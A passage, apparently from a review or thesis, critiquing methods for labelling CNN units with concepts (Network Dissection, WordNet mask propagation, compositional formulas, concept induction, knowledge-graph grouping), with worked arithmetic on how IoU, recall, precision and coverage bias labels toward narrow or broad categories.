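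That conclusion is right, but the figure is weaker evidence for superordinate units than it seems. About 43% of the 1,177 concepts come from propagation, so a share somewhat above half is not much higher. Some of the matches may also be duplicates. In Massidda and Bacciu's small example taxonomy, dog is the only annotated concept under canine, so the two have identical masks. Any unit that matches dog at 0.05 therefore also matches canine at 0.05, and canine counts as one more propagated concept. A match with a wider concept is informative only if the unit responds to at least two of that concept's annotated members.

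Massidda and Bacciu also trained directions, which are weighted combinations of all the units in a layer, to reproduce each concept's mask. As they raised the score required for a match, the share of propagated concepts among the matches grew. This may mean that layers represent broad categories better than narrow ones, but the score they used, F1, also favours concepts that cover more area. F1 is twice the overlap between the direction's active area and the concept's mask, divided by the sum of the two areas. A direction that is active everywhere gets an F1 of 0.57 for a concept that covers 40% of the area, and 0.02 for one that covers 1%.

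Researchers can also use a hierarchy after labelling, to group the unit labels. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* sorts labels under parent categories and finds that ResNet50v2 has more units under headings such as animal, and fewer under animal parts, than the older ResNet50. This grouping does not show that any unit responds to animals in general, because a network with thirty units, each for a different animal, would also have a large share under animal.

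### IoU, recall and a unit for houses

Besides IoU, Massidda and Bacciu use recall, the share of the concept's area on which the unit is active:

recall(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |L_c(x)|

Recall was chosen with polysemantic units in mind. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, its activity on cars lowers its IoU with cat but doesn't affect its recall for cat. However, recall ignores all of the unit's activity outside the concept.

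For unit 196 in the last block of ResNet-18, the two measures produce entirely different lists:

| Best labels by IoU | IoU | Best labels by recall | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.098 | bandstand | 0.631 |
| shelter | 0.035 | pavilion | 0.568 |
| building | 0.031 | shed | 0.469 |
| roof | 0.025 | greenhouse | 0.403 |
| hovel | 0.021 | circus tent | 0.401 |

At a cut-off of 0.04, only "house" remains on the IoU list. The category "building" includes "house", so propagation adds the pixels of houses to the mask for "building", but "building" scores less than a third as high as "house".

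The recall list is less impressive than it looks. Bandstand has the highest recall, at 0.631, but its IoU must be at most about 0.021, or it would appear in the IoU list. So at most about 2% of the unit's active region lies on bandstands. Bandstands are rare enough in Broden that the unit can cover most of their area even though nearly all its activity is elsewhere.

### When a wider label scores higher

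Whether the wider label has the higher IoU depends on how the unit responds to the other members of the category. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, and two sibling concepts, robin and hen, each cover 100 pixels without overlapping. Their parent, bird, covers 200.

| | Robin | Hen | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active on 50 pixels of each | | | |
| IoU | 50/150 = 0.33 | 50/150 = 0.33 | 100/200 = 0.50 |
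| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unit active on 50 pixels of robin only | | | |
| IoU | 50/150 = 0.33 | 0 | 50/250 = 0.20 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

IoU picks bird in the first case and robin in the second, as it should. The general rule is simple. Let J be the IoU of the narrow label, and let r be the share of the newly added area on which the unit is active. The active pixels in that area move into the overlap, and the inactive ones enlarge the union, so the wider label scores higher only if

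r / (1 − r) > J, or equivalently r > J / (1 + J)

For the robin label in the table, J is 0.33, so bird scores higher than robin only if the unit is active on more than a quarter of the hen's area. But scores in Network Dissection are usually much lower. If robin scores 0.05, bird scores higher once the unit is active on more than 4.8% of the area of the other birds. A unit could then get the label bird while responding far more to robins than to anything else.

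The same arithmetic shows that unit 196 does prefer houses to other buildings. Building scores 0.031, so on buildings other than houses the ratio of active to inactive pixels must be below 0.031, and the unit is active on at most 3% of their area. On houses it is active on at least 9.8%, because recall is never lower than IoU. Still, 3% would be six times the unit's average, and the unit is active on nearly half the area of sheds. It may respond to small, free-standing buildings, a category between house and building that neither label describes well. This is a guess from ten numbers, but labels drawn from a taxonomy are limited to the categories lexicographers included.

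Recall behaves differently. If the siblings C₁, C₂, … do not overlap and together make up the parent P, then

recall(P) = Σ_i (|C_i| / |P|) × recall(C_i)

When sibling categories do not overlap, their parent's recall is the average of their recalls, weighted by area, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Even a perfect bird unit would score no higher for bird than for its best-covered species, and any unevenness between species, including random variation, gives a species the highest score. Massidda and Bacciu observe that recall gave unit 196 more specialised labels than IoU did, and the averaging favours such labels whatever the network has learned.

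There are two exceptions. A parent category can have higher recall than either of two child categories if the children overlap. It can also have higher recall if annotators labelled some pixels only with the wider word, as with "building" in Broden, because those pixels belong to the parent and to none of its children.

Precision, the share of the unit's active region that lies on the concept, has the opposite bias. For disjoint siblings, the parent's precision is the sum of theirs, so it can only grow on the way up the taxonomy. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate both biases with a unit that responds to exactly the dogs and cats in a set of six animal pictures. Recall gives a perfect score to dog, cat and pet, and precision gives one to pet and animal. Only IoU singles out pet, with 0.67 for dog and 0.50 for animal. (They use the names the other way round, treating the label as a prediction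 of the unit's activity, so their "precision" is recall here.)

Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures on real units from vision and language networks. In one test they removed half of a correct label's positive examples at random, and in the other they doubled the positives by adding random examples. A sound measure should fall in both tests. IoU fell for 94% of units in the first test and for nearly all in the second. Recall fell for only 46% in the first test, where the label became too narrow. Replacing the random additions with real wider categories gave essentially the same results. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as a minimum requirement for a measure. The tests do not correct for the way a fixed activation threshold limits the scores of large concepts.

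This bias also affects the most direct comparison of narrow and wide labels. Bykov and colleagues added 473 hypernyms to ImageNet's 1,000 classes and looked for the best label for 50 random units in each of four networks. They scored labels by AUC, the probability that a random image of the concept activates the unit more than a random image of anything else. When they allowed one label per unit and set no minimum size, the best label was generally a single class. A category that makes up a small part of the dataset has an AUC close to an average of its members' AUCs, so the widest label rarely scores highest. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this form of AUC favours labels that are too specific. The result shows that units respond unevenly to the members of a category, but they could still respond to all of them more than to other things.

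### What a test of "bird" has to compare

A fair test must be able to select the wider label when it fits and reject it when it doesn't. IoU gives the wider label a better chance of being selected than recall does, provided that the activation threshold is low enough for the unit's active area to match a large concept. Correlating the unit's full range of activations with the presence of the concept requires no activation threshold. On units whose function is known, Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation separated correct labels from incorrect ones better than any other measure, with an average score of 0.88 against 0.81 for IoU.

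A higher score for bird than for robin is not enough to show that a unit encodes bird. Suppose that the first unit in the table above, which is active on 50 pixels each of robin and hen, does not respond to ostriches, which cover another 50 pixels. Bird now covers 250 pixels and its IoU is 100/250, or 0.40, still above the 0.33 for robin and for hen. A researcher cannot tell from the score that one species is missing, and therefore has to report the unit's activity on each species separately and compare it with the unit's activity on images without birds. Each species should count equally, or the one with the most pixels will decide the result. Choosing the label using some species and testing it on others would be better still.

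The next comparison is with categories outside the taxonomy. If a unit is active on 50 pixels of robin and 50 pixels of car, the union of robin and car gets the same 0.50 that bird got in the table. Joining two things that activate a unit raises the score whether or not they are related. Bird's score should therefore be compared with the scores of many random unions, each made of robin and enough unrelated concepts to match the number and area of the other birds. If one in five of these unions scores as high as bird, the taxonomy has added little. Random unions control for size and chance but not for appearance, so some unions should consist of things that look like birds or share their backgrounds, such as bats, kites and squirrels in trees.

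To label a unit "bird", we also need to check that the label fits better than the broader categories above it. Bird would fit a unit for animals in general better than robin does, and only a comparison with vertebrate or animal would reveal the mistake. The comparison also has to include categories other than animals, because a single unit can contribute to both bird and car. *HINT* (2022), which presents a method for finding the units responsible for WordNet categories above ImageNet's classes, reports such a unit in VGG-19.

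Broden is poorly suited to this test for birds because birds in its PASCAL images are labelled only as "bird". ImageNet has species labels but no outlines. Massidda and Bacciu made approximate masks for ImageNet from the boxes that annotators had drawn around objects. These masks would be precise enough to compare one bird with another, but not to distinguish a unit for birds from a unit for feathers.

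## Logical descriptions of what activates a unit

Mask propagation can test a unit only against the unions that WordNet already contains. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection with a program that tries out unions of its own, so a researcher can see whether the concepts that best match a unit are related.

### Formulas built from annotated concepts

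Their program describes a unit with a formula that joins annotated concepts by AND, OR and NOT. The mask for "robin OR hen" covers every pixel that shows either bird, the mask for "water AND blue" covers only blue water, and "AND NOT" removes the pixels of the concept that follows it. The program scores each formula's mask by its IoU with the unit's active region, which again contains the top 0.5% of activations.

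There are too many formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts, and there are about 610,000 ways to join just two of them by OR. They therefore used a beam search, which first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these to every other concept with each operator, which gives around 33,000 new formulas, and keeps the ten best of those. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

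Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU of the best description rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. We can conclude little from this rise alone, because allowing longer formulas cannot lower the best score. As with wider labels, adding a concept by OR to a label that scores 0.05 raises the score if the unit is active on more than 4.8% of the newly covered area. That threshold is about ten times the unit's average rate of activity, so a common concept is unlikely to reach it by chance, but a concept that appears in only a handful of images might.

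A formula's content is more informative than its score. Network Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with a formula of three concepts and to 0.17 with one of ten. The longest formula joins bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court and badminton court by OR, then excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields. The program had no taxonomy, and only a tiny share of the possible formulas combine such closely related concepts, so this one is hard to explain as an accident.

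"Except football fields" may be too strong, though. By the same rule, excluding a concept raises this unit's score if the unit is active on less than about 14% of the area the exclusion removes. So the unit could be many times more active on football fields than on an average image, and the search would still exclude them.

### Related and unrelated concepts

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-concept formulas by hand:

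| What the formula describes | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related concepts | 50 | kinds of tower |
| Concepts with unrelated names but a shared appearance | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts (polysemantic) | 40 | |

An OR of siblings, such as robin and hen, suggests a superordinate category, while an OR of unrelated concepts, such as robin and car, suggests a polysemantic unit. But the concept names alone are not enough to distinguish the two. Mu and Andreas think the unit for cradles, buses and fire escapes responds to vertical rails, which Broden's annotators did not label. They saw a common visual property in 28 (41%) of the 68 units whose formulas join concepts with no obvious relation. This count depends on their judgement, and a person who looks for a property shared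 by three kinds of picture will often find one.

Not all of the 50 units with related concepts are evidence of superordinate categories, either. Mu and Andreas count a formula about bathrooms as coherent, but a towel and a toilet are related because they occur in the same room, whereas robins and hens are both kinds of bird. The network had learned to recognise scenes, so a unit for the contents of a bathroom may simply help it recognise bathrooms.

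The limit on formula length also makes broad units harder to interpret. Suppose, as in the discussion of flat label lists, that a unit is active on 5 of the 100 pixels of each of twenty animals. Its IoU with ten of the animals joined by OR is 50/1,050, or 0.048, almost as high as the 0.05 it gets with all twenty. The search can therefore show that the unit is broad without having a mask for "animal", but a reader who sees ten animals in the formula cannot tell whether the unit ignores the other ten or the length limit excluded them.

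### How reliable the formulas are

Later criticism is mainly about the search. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a beam search may miss the best formula because it can discard a concept that would have been useful later. Such searches also usually add one concept at a time and use each only once, which rules out descriptions such as "(cat AND white) OR (dog AND black)". *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* offers a faster search as a partial solution. This search is certain to find the best formula within the beam but may miss a better one outside it.

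A better search might find better formulas containing different concepts, which could change the count of 50 coherent units. The count also depends on the annotations. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating text labels for units, notes that the method needs outlined images and is mainly suited to convolutional units.

Mu and Andreas measured the scene network's accuracy on the images that activated each unit. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.31 with the unit's IoU, which is some evidence that the formulas capture something useful. But in a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The formulas there described crude shortcuts, such as relying on a particular word in one of the sentences, so a unit that is easy to describe does not always help the network answer correctly.

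### Searching a hierarchy of two million classes

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) uses a taxonomy again, but not outlines. Its method, concept induction, comes from research on the formal logics behind ontologies. The method takes a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and a knowledge base, and searches for an expression that is true of everything in P and nothing in N.

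They trained a ResNet50V2 to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, kitchen, highway and skyscraper, and examined the 64 units of a fully connected layer near the output. They ran 1,370 images from ADE20K, a large collection of annotated scene photographs, through the network. For each unit, P contained the images whose activation was at least 80% of the unit's highest, and N contained those whose activation was at most 20% of it. They left out the images in between.

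The knowledge base listed the objects that annotators had found in each image, matched by name to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. A program called ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals) then searched for logical expressions to describe what activates a unit. If the hierarchy places teapots and saucepans under kitchenware, ECII can propose "kitchenware" even if no annotator used the word. It can also join two classes with AND, so "teapot AND saucepan" describes any image that contains both objects, wherever they are.

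ECII ranks an expression E by its coverage:

coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|

Z₁ is the set of positive images for which E is true, and Z₂ is the set of negative images for which E is false. Coverage is therefore the share of images that E classifies correctly. For example, unit 1's highest activation was 10.90, so its positive images were those with activations of 8.72 or above, and its negative images were those with activations of 2.18 or below. The best expression for this unit was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994.

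Every unit's best expression had a coverage above 0.96, but this is easier to achieve than it sounds. Few images come close to a unit's highest activation, so the negative set is usually much larger than the positive one. Suppose that a unit has 20 positive and 980 negative images:

| Label | Positive images it is true of | Negative images it is true of | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchenware | 20 | 100 | 0.900 |
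| Teapot | 5 | 0 | 0.985 |
| An object that is in none of the images | 0 | 0 | 0.980 |

"Teapot" scores highest, although it misses three quarters of the images that activate the unit strongly. Even a label that applies to no images scores higher than "kitchenware". A broad label can still score highest if it applies to very few negative images, but in photographs of rooms and streets, categories such as furniture and vehicle will apply to many of them. Coverage therefore tends to give higher scores to narrow labels and unusual conjunctions.

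### The test on new images

Because a label with high coverage may still be wrong, Dalal and colleagues tested each label on new images. They used it as a search term on Google Images, collected up to about 200 pictures, and ran 80% of them through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of these pictures activated the unit, regardless of how often other pictures did. They confirmed the label for unit 1 because 165 of the 186 pictures of crosswalks (88.7%) activated the unit.

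Of the 64 units, 20 had labels that were confirmed, 14 did not respond to any image, and the remaining 30 were active but their labels failed. Some labels failed badly. For example, "paper towels AND jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the pictures found with that label activated the unit.

According to the paper, a picture counted only if it produced at least 80% of the unit's highest activation, but the paper's figures contradict this. In a further test with 47 crosswalk pictures, 91% supposedly reached the cut-off of 8.72 for unit 1, yet their median activation was 4.13. A follow-up study by the same group lists the same percentages, to three decimal places, under a cut-off of zero, so the test apparently counted any activation.

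On that reading, a unit that is active most of the time can easily pass the 80% rule. Unit 43 was active for 95.5% of the pictures of its label, "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway), and for 85.0% of the pictures found with other labels, so it would probably pass with a label chosen at random. Thirteen of the 20 confirmed units were active for more than half of the other pictures.

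Dalal and colleagues also used the held-out pictures to test statistically whether a unit's activations tend to be higher for its own label than for the others. This test is better because it takes the other pictures into account. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at the 5% level. The exception was "building", which is also one of the broadest labels on the list. Fewer of ECII's second choices were confirmed (14), but all of those passed the statistical test. For unit 3, the 80% rule confirmed both the first choice, "night table", and the second, "pillow". The unit may well respond to bedrooms, one of the ten scenes the network had learned.

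### Comparison with other labelling methods

In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) ran the same test on labels from two other methods. The first, CLIP-Dissect, needs no annotations and uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to choose labels from 20,000 common English words. For the second, they gave the language model GPT-4 the object names from a unit's positive and negative images and asked what distinguished the positive images.

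| Method | Units with a confirmed label | Units that also passed the statistical test | Distinct confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The paper counts distinct labels, on the grounds that repeated labels add little, and concludes that concept induction did best. GPT-4 did best by number of units. Counting distinct labels seems less fair, since a network that has learned ten scenes may have several units for bathrooms, and a method that labels all of them "bathroom" would be right each time.

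GPT-4 mostly named scenes, as its instructions allowed. It labelled unit 1 "street scene", and 92.1% of the pictures found with that label activated the unit, compared with 29.9% of pictures for GPT-4's other labels. The figures for "crosswalk" were 88.7% and 28.9%. If the unit responds to streets in general, it will also respond to most pictures of crosswalks, and both labels will pass the 80% rule. The rule measures a form of recall, so it cannot show whether a label is too narrow. Pictures of central reservations and fire hydrants also activated the unit, which fits "street scene" better than "crosswalk".

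The same paper tested whether concepts could be recovered from the whole layer. For each candidate label, it trained a classifier to detect the concept from the activations of all 64 units. On new pictures, linear classifiers had an average accuracy of 0.915 for concept induction's labels, 0.916 for CLIP-Dissect's and 0.876 for GPT-4's. These classifiers often worked for concepts that had failed as labels for single units. Only 5.7% of fire-hydrant pictures activated the unit labelled "fire hydrant", compared with 13.2% of other pictures, but the fire-hydrant classifier had an accuracy of 0.925.

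### How often a unit is active without its concept

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) looks more closely at pictures that activate a unit without showing its concept. It measures how many do so at several cut-offs, each a percentage of the unit's highest activation:

| Label | Units | Pictures of the concept, any activation | Other pictures, any activation | Other pictures, above 20% | Other pictures, above 40% |
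|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 89.0% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% |
| Central reservation | 43 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% |
| Skyscraper | 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 together | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

A higher cut-off greatly reduces false alarms but also excludes pictures that do show the concept. For unit 1, a cut-off of 40% would be 4.36, which is above the median activation for crosswalk pictures in the earlier test, so it would exclude more than half of them.

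Requiring several units to be active at once reduces false alarms further, but so would any extra requirement, even one involving an unrelated unit. If the three skyscraper units were active independently, they would all respond together to about 20% of the other pictures. The actual figure is 29%, so they tend to share false alarms. They may all respond to something broader than skyscrapers, such as tall buildings or city views.

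The analysis treats these percentages as the chance that a detection is wrong, but that chance also depends on how rare the category is, as with AlexNet's supposed Monarch detector. Unit 62, labelled "buffet", exceeds the 20% cut-off for 12.4% of images without a buffet. If 1% of images show a buffet, around 92% of the unit's detections will be wrong, even if it responds to every buffet.

The study checked whether the percentages held for other images, using 1,050 photographs from ADE20K with missing annotations added by paid workers. For "central reservation", the share of other images that activated the unit fell from 85.0% to 44.9%. For "crosswalk", the share above the 20% cut-off rose from 6.8% to 16.4%. At the lowest cut-off, the decrease was statistically significant for 13 of 33 labels. The study then ran a second test on only the labels that had passed the first, and presented the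 result as further support. The second test adds very little, because those labels had been selected for their decrease.

### A repeat on a second collection of scenes

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with SUN2012, another collection of annotated scenes. They trained several networks on its ten largest categories and chose an InceptionV3, which had the highest validation accuracy, 92.7%. They again examined 64 units and chose positive and negative images by the same rules, but collected at most 100 images per label.

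They confirmed labels for 32 units, 29 of which also passed the statistical test. They take this as a sign that the method works on other datasets and architectures. It does produce a similar kind of result, but with the same weakness, since 18 of the 32 units were active for more than half of the pictures found with other labels.

Six of the confirmed units have the label "snowy mountain", which is almost the name of one of the ten training categories. We might expect units this close to the output to follow the training labels. Other labels are harder to explain, such as "broccoli AND cheese", which activated its unit in 94% of pictures. A network trained on kitchens and dining rooms may have a unit for food or laid tables, and the label would then be much too narrow.

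### How many labels are wider than the annotations

The hierarchy would have recovered superordinate categories if ECII had found confirmed labels broader than the annotators' words. Judging by the labels themselves, none of the 20 from ADE20K is a category such as furniture, vehicle or kitchenware, which groups objects that an annotator would name separately. Twelve are conjunctions, such as "shower stall AND cistern", which make a description narrower. The other eight are building, crosswalk, night table, slope, central reservation, road and, for two units, skyscraper. Building is broader than skyscraper, but it is an ordinary word for something in a photograph and is among Broden's labels.

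Among the 32 labels from SUN2012, the only plausible candidates are "plant", "city" and "field", which together account for four units. "Plant" and one of the two "field" units failed the statistical test, which leaves two units at most. Even these labels could be the annotators' own words. The list also contains the plural "cars" and the misspelling "brocoli", which suggests that ECII mostly looked up the annotators' words among its two million classes and returned them.

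This is weak evidence against superordinate units, because the procedure makes them hard to find. Coverage favours narrow labels, and the 80% rule confirms a narrow label for a broad unit. Also, when Dalal and colleagues tested "building", the comparison pictures, which were found with other labels, included skyscrapers, so even a perfect building unit would have seemed to produce many false alarms. This probably explains only part of the 72%, since most of the other labels were for things like saucepans and soap dishes. A fairer test would exclude comparison pictures of anything in the wider category.

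### Textures and edges in place of objects

A unit that responds to crosswalks might be responding to stripes. In 2023, Dalal and colleagues suggested that lines, round shapes, contrast or colour might activate some of their units. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) applied concept induction to such properties in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* to find out what networks pick up from the backgrounds of crop and weed photographs.

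They cut 20-by-20-pixel squares from five positions in each image and enlarged them to fit the network. Most squares showed little or nothing of the plant. They described each square by 338 measurements of edges, texture, shape and brightness, divided each measurement into ranges, and entered the ranges in a knowledge graph. They used DL-Learner instead of ECII because it can search a wider variety of expressions, although it is slower. The study covered five datasets and four network architectures, with up to 50 units from each of three depths.

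Its test was stricter than the 80% rule. The researchers set aside 30% of the images and compared a unit's activations for held-out images that fitted the expression with its activations for those that did not. They required a statistically significant difference and a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen image that fits the expression activates the unit more than a randomly chosen one that does not, minus the probability of the reverse. A value of 0.33 means that the image that fits activates the unit more in about two thirds of such pairs, if there are no ties.

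Each case paired one unit with one family of measurements. Of 105,000 cases, 48,013 reached the statistical test and 13,164 passed (27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of all cases). For the family that describes shape, DL-Learner returned "Thing" in all 7,759 runs that produced a result. "Thing" is the broadest class in the ontology and is true of every image, so it cannot distinguish one set of images from another. A search through a hierarchy can therefore fail by returning a label that is too broad as well as one that is too narrow.

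The average pass rate fell from 40.2% in the middle layers to 26.9% in the next group and 12.0% in the deepest. Part of this fall comes from the choice of tests. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet, to choose which families to test at each depth, and they tested the two most successful, edges (64.5%) and a type of striped texture filter (60.9%), only in the middle layers. But the rate for a family of texture measurements tested at all three depths also fell, from 55.2% to 46.6% to 33.6%. Deeper units therefore seem to depend less on simple texture. They may respond to objects or parts, but the knowledge graph had no such categories to compare them with.

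## Grouping labelled units by relations in a knowledge graph

Concept induction uses a hierarchy to choose each unit's label. Other researchers label the units first and then use a knowledge graph to group the labels. If one unit is labelled "shirt" and another "sweater", the graph links both labels to clothing, and a researcher can group the two units. Such groups make a large network easier to describe, but they don't show whether the network itself represents the units as related.

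### Linking units with similar labels

Massidda and Bacciu start from a list that pairs each unit with every concept it matches above some cut-off. They link two pairs if one unit comes before the other in the network and the two concepts are similar enough in WordNet. Any two or more pairs connected by a chain of links form a group. Pairs whose units are in the same layer cannot be linked directly, but they can join the same group through a pair from another layer.

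They call these groups "neural circuits". Olah and colleagues used the same term for their dog-head units, but they traced the weights between units, whereas this rule only requires one unit to come before the other.

Massidda and Bacciu judge similarity with a measure that Jiang and Conrath published in 1997, which combines a taxonomy with word counts from a large body of text. Let p(c) be the share of counted words that name concept c or anything beneath it, so that every mention of a robin also counts towards bird and animal. The information content of c is

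IC(c) = −log p(c)

This is high for a concept that texts rarely mention and close to zero for a category that covers almost everything. If c₀ is the most specific category that contains both c₁ and c₂, the distance between them is

d(c₁, c₂) = IC(c₁) + IC(c₂) − 2 × IC(c₀)

Software usually reports 1/d as the similarity. Two concepts are far apart if texts mention their shared category much more often than the concepts themselves. Suppose that a body of text mentions robins 50 times, hens 200 times, and birds of all kinds 1,000 times. With natural logarithms, the distance between robin and hen is log(1,000² / (50 × 200)) = log 100, or 4.6, so their similarity is 0.22. If the same text has 2,000 mentions of dogs, 10,000 of animals, 2,000 of cars, 500 of trucks, 4,000 of motor vehicles and 200,000 of physical objects, other pairs compare as follows:

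| Pair | Shared category | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen and bird | bird | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| Dog and animal | animal | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| Bird and animal | animal | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| Car and truck | motor vehicle | 2.8 | 0.36 |
| Robin and bird | bird | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| Robin and hen | bird | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Robin and dog | animal | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| Animal and car | physical object | 7.6 | 0.13 |

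Word counts can greatly affect the similarity scores. If the text mentioned robins 500 times instead of 50, and the other counts stayed the same, the similarity of robin and hen would rise to 0.43, although nothing about birds or the network had changed. The measure also uses only "is a kind of" links. The most specific category that contains both tail and bird is about as broad as "physical thing", so their similarity is low, even though vertebrates have tails. The measure can therefore group kinds of bird together, but it is not suited to grouping birds with their parts.

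### How the threshold decides the groups

Suppose that a network has seven labelled units, each in a different layer, and that their labels are robin, hen, bird, dog, animal, car and truck. With the invented word counts, the threshold for similarity produces these groups:

| Threshold | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | all seven units together |
| 0.20 | robin, hen, bird, dog, animal; car, truck |
| 0.35 | hen, bird, dog, animal; car, truck |
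| 0.50 | hen, bird; dog, animal |
| 0.70 | none |

From the same seven units, a researcher could report one animal group at a similarity threshold of 0.20 and separate bird and dog groups at 0.50. At 0.20, robin and dog are in the same group, although their similarity is only 0.14, because bird and animal connect them. Mask propagation produces broad labels such as "animal", so it also creates the links between narrow ones.

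Massidda and Bacciu describe the same pattern in real networks, where low thresholds merge everything into one group and high thresholds leave few links. They used a threshold of 0.2 for a group of units and 0.7 for a group of directions. If they calculated similarity in the usual way, with natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.2 allows the shared category to be up to about 12 times as common in text as the two concepts (using the geometric mean of their frequencies), while 0.7 allows it to be only up to about twice as common.

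The group of directions shows how strict the 0.7 threshold is. It has 16 directions for six concepts, including the nested concepts animal, vertebrate and placental (a mammal whose young develop with a placenta). In Broden's PASCAL images, five of the six kinds of animal are placental mammals, so these three concepts have similar masks. Directions trained to reproduce those masks may be near copies of one another.

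In ResNet-18, labels chosen by recall gave more groups than labels chosen by IoU, even though Massidda and Bacciu had set the cut-offs to give similar numbers of concepts. Recall often gives one unit several narrow labels, as it did for unit 196, and each extra label is another chance for a link. Massidda and Bacciu count the larger number of groups in favour of recall, but the difference may only reflect how many labels each unit has.

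Their main example is a group of 27 AlexNet units with six labels: clothing, garment, trousers, sweater, shirt and jersey. The units labelled "clothing" may be more interesting than the links between shirts and sweaters, because at the recall cut-off of 0.3 such a unit must be active on more than 30% of the area annotated as clothing. But a unit for jerseys could still meet that cut-off if jerseys made up enough of the area.

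### Links that follow from the labels alone

Suppose a researcher has labelled 100 units, and 30 of the labels are kinds of animal. Of the 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of units, 30 × 29 / 2 = 435, or 8.8%, are pairs with animal labels. The researcher can link all 435 without looking at the network again.

It is therefore circular to cite the 435 links as evidence that the network groups animals together.

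A simple check is to shuffle the labels at random among the units of each layer. Massidda and Bacciu's rule uses only the labels and the order of the layers, so it then produces groups with the same concepts and the same numbers of units as before, but made up of different units. A finding about the network has to depend on which units are in the group, so it should disappear, or at least weaken, after the shuffle.

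The number of units with animal labels can be informative even before anyone links the labels. Thirty such units in a hundred would be far more than expected by chance if only 5% of the available labels were animals, but about the expected number if 30% were. Even a surplus could consist of narrow units that each respond to a different animal.

### Relations checked on photographs

*Towards Understanding Deep Representations in CNN* (Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo, 2024) examines which relations a network has learned by checking them on new images. The researchers used a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and Network Dissection assigned 162 different labels to units in its last convolutional layer. They kept the convolutional layers fixed and trained a linear classifier on top for two other datasets. Action40 has 9,532 photographs of 40 actions, such as riding a bike, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000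 very small pictures in ten classes.

For each image, they took the labels of the ten units with the highest average activation, which they call local concepts. For each class, they took the labels of the ten units most useful to the classifier, which they call global concepts. They then searched the CommonSense Knowledge Graph for direct relations between every pair of concepts from the same list of ten. This graph combines seven sources, including WordNet and ConceptNet, and has over two million concepts and 58 kinds of relation.

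For Action40, the search produced 339 candidate relations between global concepts and 2,495 between local concepts. For CIFAR-10, it produced 137 and 2,176. These candidates have the same circularity as the animal pairs, because once two labels are on the same list of ten, whether there is a relation between them depends only on the graph.

To check the candidates, Ferreira dos Santos and Mileo used Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with annotated objects and relations. They ran the images that show a relation through the network. If the units for both of its concepts were among the ten most active, they inferred that the network had probably learned the relation. To be more certain, they also reported the share of relations that passed more than once. For global relations, it was 8% for Action40 and 2% for CIFAR-10, or roughly 27 and 3 relations. For local relations, it was 9% and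 3%. These shares also depend on how strictly they matched the names of relations in the two sources.

The main example is the class "riding a bike". The graph gave ten local candidates for one photograph in the class and three global candidates for the whole class. Only "wheel is part of a bicycle" passed the check, and it was on both lists.

This result does not show that the network has learned that wheels are part of bicycles. Almost every photograph of a bicycle shows wheels, so a unit that responds to bicycles and a unit that responds to wheels will often be active together. They would also be active together for a photograph of a bicycle frame with a loose wheel beside it, where the wheel is not part of the bicycle. The check included no images of this kind, so it cannot distinguish a learned relation from two separate detectors.

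The check also gives the same result for different relations between the same two things. If the units for person and horse are both active, they count as evidence for "person on horse" when the photograph shows a rider and for "person beside horse" when it shows someone standing next to a horse, even if the network responds identically to both photographs.

Common relations can pass by chance. Suppose that each image activates ten of the 162 labels at random. Both labels in a given pair would then be activated in 0.35% of images (10/162 × 9/161). A relation that appears in 100 images would have about a 5% chance of passing at least twice, but one that appears in 1,000 images would have about an 86% chance. Real labels are not random, so these figures only illustrate the problem, but passing more than once is weak evidence unless we know how many images were tried. The graph is also not fully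 independent of the images, because Visual Genome is one of its seven sources.

### What the thesis adds

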